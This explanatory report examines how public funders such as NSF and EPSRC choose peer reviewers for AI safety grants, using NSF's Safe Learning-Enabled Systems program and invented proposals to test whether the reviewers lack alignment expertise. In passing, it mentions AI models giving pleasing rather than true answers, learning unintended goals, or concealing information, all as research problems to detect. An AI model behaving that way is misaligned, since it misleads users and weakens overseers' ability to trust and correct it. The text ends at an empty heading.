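# Who Reviews AI Safety Grant Proposals at Public Funders, and Whether Their Expertise Fits

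## How public funders choose reviewers, and what the complaint claims

Public research funders in the United States and the United Kingdom give grants for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe. They choose between proposals largely by peer review. Outside researchers score each proposal and explain their scores, and the funder's staff use these reviews to recommend which projects to fund. The reviewers therefore have some influence over the direction of AI safety research.

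Critics often complain that the wrong people review AI safety proposals. They argue that most reviewers come from mainstream machine learning, from research on bias and discrimination, or from the mathematical verification of software. They say these reviewers expect a kind of rigor and a track record that early-stage work on controlling very capable AI cannot offer, and that this hurts applicants outside universities most.

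### The fields involved

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers may learn to give pleasing answers instead of true ones, and the fault gets harder to spot when the questions are too difficult for the raters to check. An alignment researcher might look for a training method that avoids this fault or a way to detect it. Worry about frontier risk, the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, motivates much of this work. Such harm could occur if a model helped an attacker shut down a power grid.

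Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers can use them to prove that a railway signaling program will never give two trains a green light for the same stretch of track. The proof covers every input the specification allows, which testing rarely can. But somebody first has to define "safe" exactly, which is manageable for a railway signal and much harder for a system that should do what the user intends.

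Fairness research deals with bias, discrimination and other social harms of AI systems in use. A typical project might measure whether a bank's loan-scoring model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The researcher can collect data on the model and the applicants because both already exist, whereas an alignment project about systems that nobody has built yet has no such data.

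Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, an idea from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field do not yet agree on its problems, methods or tests of success. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton, when rival schools each had their own theory and favorite observations. In alignment research, one person may accept only a proof as progress while another accepts a reduction in bad behavior on a test, and a reviewer has no agreed standard for deciding between them.

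### The path of a proposal

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research across science and engineering. It receives about 40,000 proposals a year and funds about 10,000, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026).

A proposal first goes to the program the applicant picked. NSF staff check that it is complete, on time and in the right format. If it falls outside the program's scope, they usually try to move it to a more suitable one. Each program also has rules on who may apply. NSF can return a proposal that fails these checks "without review", meaning no outside expert reads it. Some checks touch on the science. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals in a $20 million AI safety program, required staff to return any proposal without a labeled section on how the team would validate its safety guarantees.

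A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on the agency's staff, then reads the proposal and usually picks three to ten outside experts to read it too. (The minimum is now two, and NSF staff can supply one of those reviews, under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). NSF (2026) expects to replace the whole rulebook in early 2027.)

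Some of the experts serve on a panel and others review ad hoc. NSF gives each panelist a relatively large number of proposals to rate, then convenes the panel for several days to discuss them. An ad hoc reviewer reads one proposal, rarely two, and submits a written opinion without attending the meeting. The panelists see the ad hoc ratings only after submitting their own. An ad hoc reviewer can supply knowledge that the panel lacks, but cannot respond if the panel misreads the proposal or dismisses the review.

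All NSF reviewers score proposals on two criteria: Intellectual Merit, the potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts, the potential to benefit society. For both, NSF asks reviewers whether the ideas are original or potentially transformative. It also asks whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success, how well qualified the team is, and whether the team has adequate resources. Programs can add their own criteria.

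The scores are advisory. The program officer considers them and recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who normally gives the final approval on scientific grounds. A grants officer then checks the finances and commits the money. The National Science Board, NSF's governing body, concluded in 2025 that the staff who run programs should have as much power over decisions as possible. A program officer who understands alignment research could in principle recommend a proposal that the panel disliked. Program officers also choose the panel, and could choose the wrong reviewers if they don't understand the field.

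The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) works similarly. Its portfolio managers choose reviewers, as a program officer would, and a panel then uses the written reviews to rank proposals by priority.

### Where the reviewers come from

Program officers start with the people they know in a field. NSF's *Merit Review*, an older guide, lists other sources of reviewers, including the proposal's own references, the programs of recent professional meetings and searches of journal articles. For an alignment proposal, the references are probably the most useful of these, since the proposal is likely to cite other alignment researchers.

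NSF also invites applicants to suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, though the program officer may ignore both lists. Applicants using the UK's new national funding service cannot nominate reviewers, according to EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal*.

Since May 2025, researchers have also been able to join NSF's reviewer pool without an invitation from staff, through a feature described in NSF's *Research.gov Account Management*. The agency welcomes volunteers from industry and nonprofits as well as universities, so staff of nonacademic safety organizations, meaning nonprofits and companies whose main work is AI safety research, can volunteer. Program officers still choose the reviewers, and a young field has fewer people with the qualifications that NSF's *Reviewing for the U.S. National Science Foundation* describes as typical: an advanced degree and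 substantial research experience.

EPSRC relies first on a standing college of reviewers, which has more than 6,000 members according to EPSRC's *Peer Review College*. All members receive training and commit to a number of reviews each year. A portfolio manager labels each proposal with research areas, topics and keywords, and software lists the people with the same labels. The manager makes the final choice and normally approaches at least four reviewers. If a proposal spans several fields, the manager assigns a percentage to each field and recruits reviewers accordingly, preferring people who work where the fields meet.

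The choice of reviewers depends heavily on a proposal's labels. Suppose a proposal on detecting deception by language models is labeled "machine learning" and "verification". The software will list experts in those fields, who may never have thought about deceptive models. The portfolio manager can choose reviewers who aren't on the list, but has to know that there is a reason to.

EPSRC reports that panel members typically give its choice of reviewers approval ratings between 90 and 95 percent. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The figure covers all of engineering and physical science, so a poor match in one tiny field would hardly change it. EPSRC also draws panel members from the same college as its reviewers where possible, according to its *Panel member selection and participant roles*, and a panel without an alignment specialist may not notice that the reviewers lacked one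 too.

NSF wants each group of reviewers to include both specialists in the relevant subfields and people with broader knowledge who can judge the benefits to society. So a panel on alignment can reasonably include a machine learning professor who doesn't specialize in alignment. An expertise mismatch occurs when nobody in the group has the specialist knowledge needed to judge a proposal. The written rules can't show how often this happens, because they describe how staff should choose reviewers but don't record whom they chose.

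### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The funder then has to remove experts with a stake in the result. Under NSF's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest*, reviewers cannot judge a proposal if they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest in the outcome. NSF may also bar an applicant's current and former collaborators, former doctoral students and advisers, and people with ties to the applicant's organization, such as a recent job there or a speaking fee from it. The agency can waive any of these rules.

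The British rules leave more to judgment. *Declaration of interests*, the guidance from EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), allows people in the same field to review each other's work even if they know each other. It counts "close regular collaboration" as a conflict if the reviewer feels unable to give an unbiased opinion. Other conflicts include a shared employer, a letter of support for the application, a supervisory relationship within the last three years, and pay of more than £5,000 a year from the applicant's organization.

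These rules are meant to stop people from scoring their friends' proposals, and in a large field they exclude few qualified reviewers. If 6,000 people could judge a proposal and the applicants have written papers with 30 of them, removing those coauthors shrinks the pool by half a percent. If only 60 people know the subject well, removing the same 30 halves it. Excluding people who share an employer with the applicants shrinks the pool further if a few organizations employ most of the specialists. The replacements will tend to be at a greater intellectual distance, meaning that their own published work is further from the proposal's subject.

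In February 2026, NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, told the National Science Board that the agency has difficulty recruiting reviewers in small research communities and rapidly developing technologies (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). He said NSF would start addressing this by revising its conflict-of-interest policies. Cobb's report doesn't single out any field, but alignment research fits both descriptions.

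The revision that followed looks likely to make recruiting harder. In June 2026 the Biophysical Society reported that, from August 3, NSF would bar reviewers from an entire panel if they had an institutional conflict over even one proposal. Until then, reviewers could generally stay on the panel and step out while it dealt with their own institution's proposal. NSF said it wanted a uniform policy across the agency. If a subject's specialists worked at 15 institutions, and ten of those institutions had proposals before the same panel, the new rule would leave only specialists from the other five eligible to serve, where previously people from all 15 could, unless NSF split the proposals between panels or asked for ad hoc reviews.

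### The complaint as four claims

The complaint is easier to test in pieces. It amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. The reviewer pool contains few alignment specialists.
2. Nonspecialists judge alignment proposals differently from specialists.
3. The usual criteria make that difference count.
4. Different proposals win awards as a result.

Each claim needs different evidence. Published panel lists and surveys of AI researchers can help show who is in the reviewer pool. The ideal test of whether nonspecialists judge differently would give the same proposals to reviewers whose own work is closer to or further from the topic, then compare their scores. Outsiders may be harsher because they do not see the point of a project, or more generous because they miss its flaws.

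NSF asks reviewers how qualified a team is, which invites them to look at past work, and a new group in a new field has little to show. Reviewers must also consider whether a plan includes a way to assess success, but a preparadigmatic field has no agreed way to do this. NSF's question about transformative ideas, however, should favor early-stage work.

Even a real difference in scores might not change which proposals get funded. If nonspecialists score every proposal in the competition one point lower, the ranking stays the same. A program officer can also fund a project despite a middling score.

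The full complaint is true only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full complaint about a 24 percent chance. Good evidence that specialists are scarce does not by itself show that any good project lost its funding.

### Other reasons for a portfolio with little alignment work

If few of a public funder's AI safety grants go to alignment research, the reviewers may be responsible, but three other explanations would also account for it.

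The written criteria may be the reason an exploratory project scores poorly. If a call for proposals demands a precise safety guarantee, an alignment specialist who follows the instructions will mark the project down just as a formal methods expert would, so changing the reviewers would not raise its score.

Eligibility rules may have excluded some people before review. NSF opened its safe learning program to US universities and to US nonprofits with direct ties to research or education, such as independent research laboratories. A nonprofit safety organization could perhaps qualify, but companies and researchers applying alone could not.

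Alternatively, few alignment researchers may have applied, perhaps because they had other funding or expected to be rejected. If they expected rejection, the reviewers' reputation would be shaping the field even if the reviewers hadn't rejected anyone.

A list of winners is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and makes 20 awards, two of them for alignment research. If ten of the proposals were about alignment, then alignment proposals and all others succeeded at the same rate, 20 percent. If 40 were about alignment, 5 percent of those succeeded and 30 percent of the others did, but the list of winners would be the same.

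Funders keep most of the missing information confidential. NSF releases funded proposals on request, with some exceptions, but makes no such provision for rejected ones. It sends applicants the reviews of their own proposals after removing anything that could identify the reviewers. The public cannot attend panel meetings because, according to NSF's *Proposal Review Panels*, the discussions cover proprietary technical information, salaries and personal details.

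Rejected applicants are free to talk about their reviews, and their accounts can show that a reviewer misunderstood a proposal. But these accounts are a poor sample, because applicants who feel wronged have the most reason to speak up. An applicant who reads that a plan "lacks rigor" also cannot tell whether the comment came from an outsider who didn't understand the plan or from an alignment specialist who understood it and thought it was weak.

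## The US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning-enabled systems

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is a useful test of the complaint. A private funder concerned about risks from frontier AI helped pay for it, yet most of the grant winners came from fields that study robots, vehicles and other machines. If alignment researchers have missed out on public money because of unsuitable reviewers, this program is a likely place for that to have happened.

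NSF ran two rounds under one call for proposals (NSF 23-562), with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It planned to spend $10 million on about nine projects in each round. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and classed it as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, was also a partner.

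A learning-enabled system is a system with a machine learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. NSF's definition also covered models that developers adapt to many uses, so a project on chatbots could qualify.

### What applicants had to write

Every proposal needed four labeled sections: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. Suppose a team wanted to make a self-driving shuttle safer for pedestrians. Its proposal might have contained the following:

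- **Components:** a description of the neural network that recognizes pedestrians, and the reasons it suits the shuttle.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the whole shuttle, from the camera to the brakes, and why it matters. The team might promise that the shuttle will stop in time in all but one in a million encounters with a pedestrian.
- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the promise holds, such as dry roads and speeds below 20 miles per hour, and a software-assisted way to measure how far the shuttle keeps it.
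- **Validation:** a plan to check these methods in simulations, on prototypes and on a real shuttle, which could be a scaled-down one.

NSF staff had to return a proposal without review if it lacked one of the four sections, or if it was for a larger project and its validation plan included no experiment on an actual system. Reviewers then judged the remaining proposals on the content of the four sections as well as the two criteria that NSF applies to every proposal.

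NSF required applicants to state a safety property precisely and support it with rigorous evidence. It accepted experiments as well as mathematical proofs, and acknowledged that checking a system's safety for every possible input may be impossible. The shuttle team can meet this requirement fairly easily, but a team worried about a chatbot pursuing its own goals would struggle, because nobody has a precise test for whether a chatbot is doing so.

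Even so, NSF left room for alignment research. Its list of dangerous failures included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a problem many alignment researchers study, as when a chatbot learns to please its raters. NSF also invited new methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find bad behavior that external testing would miss. This is the aim of interpretability research, a large part of alignment work.

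The program excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a team studying how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions would have had to seek funding elsewhere. It also excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate at its ordinary task.

### Who could apply

Only US universities and research or education nonprofits could apply. Company staff could apparently still join a university's team, since NSF's sample list of project personnel includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation. Employees of the two philanthropic partners could not have any role in a proposal.

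NSF allowed each investigator, senior team member or consultant to appear on only one proposal per deadline. This rule stops a few famous researchers from dominating a competition, but it restricts a small field like alignment more than a large one like robotics. If only ten established professors in the country work on alignment, at most ten proposals per round can have one of them on the team.

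### Who chose the reviewers

The program's contacts were four program officers from three divisions of NSF's computing directorate. Jie Yang worked in the division for information and intelligent systems, David Corman in the division for computers and networks, and Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar in the division for the foundations of computing.

Prabhakar works on formal methods. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2025), a report on the program, cites a 2024 survey that Prabhakar co-wrote on the formal verification of autonomous systems that rely on cameras. NSF's call gives only the divisions of the other three, and those divisions are too broad to show their specialties. So at least one of the four knew formal methods well, but it is unclear how much any of them knew about alignment research.

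NSF set no special rule about the reviewers' expertise, so its usual practice applied. Program officers did not have to include an alignment specialist or a control theorist.

Applicants had to list everyone involved in their project, including unpaid collaborators and members of advisory committees, and NSF used the list when it selected reviewers. An alignment specialist who agreed to advise a team therefore probably could not review its proposal. In a small field, recruiting several good advisers may rule out some of the people best qualified to review the proposal.

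NSF's staff may also have met potential reviewers in 2022, the year before the call, when NSF held a workshop on safety and trust in AI. According to CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop*, a page on a website for researchers who study machines under software control, the discussions would approach the subject particularly through formal methods and theory, though the organizers also welcomed people from AI and machine learning. Contacts made there make it more likely that NSF invited formal methods experts to review, but this is weak evidence because a workshop's guests and a program's reviewers can be quite different people.

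The philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could not correct a poor choice of reviewers. NSF managed the review and made the award decisions, while the partners could only observe. They had access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews without the reviewers' names. An Open Philanthropy observer who saw a panel misunderstand an alignment proposal could not have voted or submitted a score to counter its judgment.

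### Who won the first round

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, totaling $10.9 million, and published a short summary of each. The table groups them by the kind of system mentioned in the title or summary. "Machines" means robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous systems. "Generative AI" means models that produce text or other content. "General methods" covers projects with neither in their summaries.

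| Host | What the team set out to do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars and step in when needed | Machines |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare or unexpected events | Machines |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles | Machines |
| Virginia | Stress-test the software of self-driving cars | Machines |
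| Nebraska, Augusta | Assess the safety of autonomous systems | Machines |
| Harvard | Give theoretical assurances that generative AI behaves as intended | Generative AI |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce safety constraints on AI that generates sequences | Generative AI |
| Wisconsin | Detect data that differ from what a system normally sees | General methods |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Provide safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error | General methods |
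| Pennsylvania | Build a trial-and-error learning method with precise safety guarantees | General methods |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balance safety risks against the need to learn in unknown environments | General methods |

Of the 11 projects, five are about machines, two are about generative AI and four are about general methods. The University of Pennsylvania's two projects arguably belong in the first group too, which would bring it to seven, because faculty from the university's GRASP robotics laboratory contributed to both (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*).

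Of the 11 projects, Harvard's is the most clearly alignment research. Its full title refers to a theoretical view of generative AI safety in the "near and long term", and its goal is to keep AI systems from straying from their intended behavior. The UCLA and Illinois project partly fits, since NSF expected it to help align AI systems with human values, among several other benefits. None of the 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, although NSF had invited such work.

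The UCLA and Illinois summary is also the only one to mention bias and discrimination. The complaint lists fairness researchers as unsuitable judges, but there is little sign that their interests shaped this program's awards.

All the hosts were universities or, in Augusta's case, a university's research institute. The ban on companies cannot fully explain the absence of nonacademic safety organizations, because independent research nonprofits were eligible. Safety nonprofits either did not apply or applied and were rejected.

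### The second round and the 2025 workshop

Public information on the second round is patchier, but universities and project websites describe at least three awards:

- The University of New Hampshire received about $1.5 million for *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a project on robots that help older people stay in their homes.
- Georgia Tech received $400,000 for a project that draws on control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.
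- Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads a project on testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles, which CPS-VO lists.

A fourth project, on autonomous vehicles at the University of Delaware, probably belongs to this round too, because its name resembles the program's and it was not among the first 11. All four projects are hosted by universities and concern robots, vehicles or similar systems. But NSF planned nine awards for the round, and the others may have been different.

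The Delaware project also shows a weakness of sorting projects by system. Its web page, Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, lists papers on whether a model makes correct predictions for the right reasons and on explaining its failures in terms of human concepts. These are interpretability questions, which a reader who saw only the words "autonomous vehicle" would miss. Some projects in the table may likewise be closer to alignment research than their summaries suggest.

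In February 2025 the program's investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania. In their report on the meeting, Alur and colleagues wrote that most of these investigators come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system within set limits, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Cyber-physical systems, which the table groups together, are machines in which software senses and controls something physical.

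The report's statement comes from people close to the program and agrees with the table, but it gives no count. Also, "roots" may describe a person's training better than their current work. A researcher who trained in control theory could well be studying language models now.

The organizers apparently thought the group was too narrow. They invited researchers on machine learning theory and language models to join the discussion, and they named four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: formal methods, machine learning theory, human-AI interaction, and the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They did not list alignment research as a separate community, although the participants discussed some of its topics, including interpretability and AI agents.

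One of NSF's stated aims was to create a community of researchers on safe learning-enabled systems. It seems to have partly succeeded, and program officers can now naturally turn to members of that community to review AI safety proposals. The awards may therefore be better evidence of who will review the next program than of who reviewed this one.

### From the winners to the reviewers

Most of the winners came from control theory and related fields, but that is not enough to infer that the reviewers did too, or that they preferred proposals similar to their own work.

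The first half of this argument is plausible. Program officers match reviewers to proposals, and one who receives 40 proposals on robots and vehicles and ten on language models will mostly need experts on robots and vehicles. But then the applicants' fields determined the reviewers' fields, and the mix of winners would look the same even if every reviewer was fair. The complaint depends on who read the ten proposals on language models. A panel could consist mostly of control theorists and still include two or three people who understood those ten well.

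Only two of NSF's 11 first-round awards went to generative AI projects. Attributing this to the reviewers requires showing that they explain it better than the applicants or the criteria do. If 30 percent of the proposals were about generative AI and were as good as the rest, and NSF chose without regard to topic, it would have picked two or fewer generative AI projects about 31 percent of the time, so the actual result would be unremarkable. If half the proposals were about generative AI, a result this low would have occurred only about 3 percent of the time and would call for an explanation. The mix of applicants is unknown, so the result could be either fair or suspicious.

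There is reason to think few alignment researchers applied. The first deadline came 88 days after NSF published the call, which favored laboratories that already had a team and a suitable system, such as a robotics group that could propose experiments on its own robots. Many alignment researchers worked at AI companies, which could not apply. ChatGPT was only about three months old when the call came out, which gave few university groups time to build a research program around it.

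The criteria may also have discouraged some alignment proposals or led to their rejection. NSF wanted teams to demonstrate safety guarantees, but an interpretability team that found a dangerous behavior inside a model would have a hard time showing that no others remain. An alignment specialist on the panel would have had to apply the same criteria. NSF did leave reviewers some freedom by asking for "rigorous" rather than "ad-hoc" validation without defining either word, so their backgrounds could have affected their judgments. A formal methods expert and an interpretability researcher, for example, might disagree about whether a set of careful experiments on one language model is rigorous.

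The Harvard award counts against the strongest version of the complaint, that these reviewers would reject any project about the long-term safety of generative AI. But NSF's summary describes the project's methods as mathematically rigorous, with solid theoretical assurances, so a panel of formal methods experts would probably like it, as would anyone who took the call's criteria seriously. An award for an exploratory, purely experimental alignment project would have been better evidence that the program was open to the whole field.

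Open Philanthropy, the partner most concerned with frontier risk, wrote in its description of the grant that NSF would fund research aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. It had therefore endorsed the emphasis on guarantees before any reviewer read a proposal. This makes the criteria look even more important, because if the emphasis was a mistake, it was made by the people who planned the program rather than by its reviewers.

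The partners had the proposals and anonymous reviews, so they could also have tested the complaint by comparing the scores of alignment proposals with those of proposals on robots and vehicles. A large gap would have been a warning, though without the reviewers' names the partners would have struggled to tell whether the low scores came from people outside alignment research.

### The case for these reviewers

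If the reviewers did come mostly from control theory, cyber-physical systems and formal methods, there is a good case that they were the right people for the program NSF designed.

The four required sections match how these researchers already work. A control theorist routinely defines a set of safe states, such as the positions in which a drone is clear of the ceiling, and then tries to show that the drone never leaves it. A formal methods expert writes precise specifications and knows how a careless one can be true but useless. An expert on cyber-physical systems knows what tends to go wrong when a method moves from a simulator to a real vehicle.

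The shuttle described earlier should fail to stop in at most one in a million encounters. To show this with 95 percent confidence by random testing alone, the team would need about three million test encounters without a failure. If its validation plan contains only 10,000 simulated encounters, even a perfect result would only show that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times the promised rate. A reviewer who works on verification would probably notice this within minutes, but an alignment researcher who has spent years studying deceptive chatbots might not.

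Unreasonable assumptions are harder to spot. Alur and colleagues explain that worst-case safety proofs depend on assumptions about the environment, while statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the inputs and can miss rare events. For example, a proof that a car is safe in any weather resembling its training data may not cover its first heavy snowfall. Judging whether such an assumption is reasonable takes experience with real systems. At least five of the 11 first-round projects, and perhaps seven, were mainly about systems of this kind.

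Some winning teams combined these fields. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, described the Illinois and South Carolina project as a collaboration between a professor of mechanical engineering, a computer scientist and an electrical engineer. A panel without a control theorist would probably have been poorly suited to judge the project.

The case is weaker for generative AI. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification scales poorly to large models and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is misleading. They add that strong mathematical bounds on language models' behavior are difficult to establish in practice. Experts in these methods know about these limits but may be unfamiliar with other approaches.

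Suppose an interpretability team proposes to look inside a language model for signs that it is concealing information. A verification expert can fairly point out that the team offers no guarantee. But the panel also needs someone who follows interpretability research to judge whether the method improves on earlier attempts, whether those signs have misled other researchers, and whether a modest success would be useful. If this program had an expertise mismatch, it was probably in the review of proposals like this one. NSF had invited them, but the call's other requirements gave its program officers little reason to expect them.

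## How rigor, feasibility and track record apply to an early-stage alignment proposal

Two invented proposals show why criteria that one team meets easily can be hard for another. Each team asks a public funder for $800,000 over three years.

Three researchers at a small nonprofit propose the goals project to define and detect goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes an example from a simple computer game, where a mouse trained to open chests with keys may learn to hoard the keys instead. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably learned the wrong goal. This is a rough measure, and according to the paper, the wrong goal is hard to define even in a game this small. No accepted measure exists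 for language models. The nonprofit's earlier work consists of two preprints and a dozen forum posts.

In the steering project, a university group proposes to certify error bounds for a neural network that steers a small delivery vehicle. This means proving that the steering angle never strays too far from the correct one. The group has published 40 peer-reviewed papers and finished two earlier grants on time.

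### Rigor

A reviewer assessing rigor asks what exactly the team will show, and what result would prove it wrong.

The steering group can answer in one sentence that, for every daylight image taken within 30 centimeters of the lane's center, the network's steering angle will be within two degrees of a trusted conventional controller's. Verification software can then try to prove the claim or find an image that disproves it. Reviewers may object that the claim leaves out rain and glare, but the group can widen the range of images or admit the limit.

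The nonprofit can't write such a sentence, because it is asking for money to find the definition it would need. It would struggle even to complete an application to a program like NSF's, which has four required sections that include a precise account of safety. But it can be rigorous in other ways, such as listing cases that any good definition must get right. For example, the key-hoarding mouse should count as having the wrong goal, while a mouse that wants chests but keeps getting lost should not. The team can also say in advance which failures would make it drop a candidate definition.

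Work in this area can also be mathematically precise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines goal misgeneralization while studying how to train an AI to report what it believes. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about rainfall, which their instruments record, but not about sunshine, which they don't. During training, an AI that reports its real beliefs can earn the same rewards as one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

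A reviewer who knew this result might ask how the nonprofit's test would distinguish two models that behave identically in training, which is a hard but fair question. A reviewer who didn't know the literature might ask the much less useful question of why the proposal has no error bound. The nonprofit's project isn't redundant, though, because the new definition relies on a diagram of what causes what in the AI's environment. That diagram is easy to draw for a weather station and much harder for a chatbot.

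Some people in the field want reviewers to demand more rigor. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers need stronger evidence than most machine learning researchers, because they have to show that a dangerous behavior will not occur, even in rare cases or when somebody tries to provoke it. If a model passes 99.9 percent of its tests, a result that would impress most engineers, a safety researcher still has to worry about the 0.1 percent it fails.

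In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case results or tests against an adversary. None cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. The sample is tiny and Navaie assessed the papers alone, but a reviewer could find alignment research poorly verified without being prejudiced against it. Navaie's standard is meant for claims that a system is safe, and the nonprofit isn't making one yet. A reviewer who applied that standard to its first year would be asking for the evidence too early.

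### Feasibility

Next, a reviewer asks whether the team can finish the planned work within the proposed budget. The usual evidence is a preliminary result, access to the right equipment and a realistic schedule.

The steering group has already certified a smaller network, and it owns the vehicle. It still has to scale up the method and confirm the result on the road, and both steps are uncertain. If a reviewer gives each step a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is about 80 percent.

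The researchers on the goals project must find a definition, turn it into a test and get the test to work on a language model. If a reviewer gives these uncertain steps chances of 50, 60 and 50 percent, the whole plan has a 15 percent chance of success. That estimate is fair to the nonprofit, whose own researchers might give similar numbers.

But a reviewer who scores only the chance of complete success will miss differences in how much projects could teach if they fail. Suppose the nonprofit tries eight definitions and they all break on the same kind of case. A clear account of why they failed could still save other researchers years. If the steering project fails, though, the group has probably learned the limits of one method.

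### Track record

The steering group's 40 papers have already been peer reviewed, so a reviewer can rely to some extent on the judgment of journals and conferences. The nonprofit's forum posts haven't been peer reviewed, and while some may have changed how other researchers think, others may have been ignored or refuted in the comments. A reviewer who has never used the forum would have to read the posts and the replies to find out which, but an alignment specialist may have read them already.

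Funders who specialize in alignment do use this kind of record. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, described what the Long-Term Future Fund, a private grantmaker, looked for. Wentworth, an independent researcher who had received several of its grants, wrote that an applicant usually needed one of three things:

- an application that showed a clear understanding of the alignment problem and a serious strategy
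- a reference from someone the fund's managers knew and trusted
- public writing, typically forum posts, that showed the same understanding and strategy

The private fund also considered past work, but its managers knew how to judge it. A public funder could do the same if one of its reviewers knew the forum. It would have more trouble relying on a trusted reference, because that favors people with friends in a small community, a kind of favoritism that conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to prevent.

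### How the scores are combined

Funders also combine scores in different ways, and this can decide which proposal wins. The table adds a third invented proposal, a routine project to write more questions for an existing safety test. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the pass mark for each criterion is 5.

| Proposal | Importance | Rigor | Feasibility | Track record | Average | Passes every criterion? |
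|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering project | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Goals project | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6.0 | No |
| Routine project | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.75 | Yes |

If the funder ranks proposals by average score, the goals project comes second. If every proposal must pass every criterion, as in the UK's Alignment Project, the goals project is rejected however high it scores for importance, and the routine project takes its place.

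A pass-all rule also makes small differences of opinion matter more. Raising the goals project's feasibility score from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter of a point to its average, but under the pass-all rule it keeps the project from being eliminated. That one-point difference could easily depend on who reviews the proposal.

Unconventional proposals are at the greatest disadvantage because more than one of their scores is in doubt. If the chances are independent, a proposal with an 80 percent chance of passing each of four criteria has a 41 percent chance of passing them all, compared with 81 percent for a proposal with a 95 percent chance on each. In practice, a reviewer who likes a proposal tends to score it well on everything, so the gap is probably smaller.

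There is a good reason for the rule, though. A proposal that scores 9 for importance, 8 for rigor, 8 for track record and 1 for feasibility averages 6.5, which beats the goals project. But a 1 for feasibility may mean that the plan can't work at all, perhaps because it needs data that nobody can collect, and few taxpayers would want to fund such a plan just because the team was distinguished.

### The argument that alignment is preparadigmatic

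Many alignment researchers would say that the nonprofit's low scores reflect the state of the field more than the quality of the team. Wentworth argues that people studying alignment lack both answers and "the right frames for thinking about the problems". In Wentworth's view, alignment is largely a future problem involving technology that hasn't been invented yet, so working out how to think about it is central to the work. Wentworth concludes that the field needs newcomers who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers.

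Wentworth points out that an alignment researcher, like the early writers on light whom Kuhn describes, can't take shared ideas for granted and has to explain why a problem matters and why a method might work, often by informal argument. A proposal may therefore have ten pages of background and two of methods when the reviewer expects the opposite.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page by the research group Dovetail, makes the same diagnosis but adds that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining. Because researchers still lack shared concepts, many of Dovetail's projects are attempts to find definitions, much like the first year of the goals project.

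A researcher who writes as TsviBT, and who worked on AGI alignment for about a decade, writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that the most important problems tend to be "illegible". Others have trouble recognizing and assessing these problems, so work on them is less likely to attract funding, jobs and collaborators. TsviBT compares researchers who discuss only neat empirical or mathematical questions to someone searching under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

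If TsviBT is right, the usual criteria steer money away from the problems that matter most, which is worse than adding some noise to the scores. Careful reviewers who apply the criteria well would do this more reliably than careless ones. But if work on problems with clear tests will eventually help with the hard ones, it makes sense to start with the problems that have clear tests.

### The reply from experimental work

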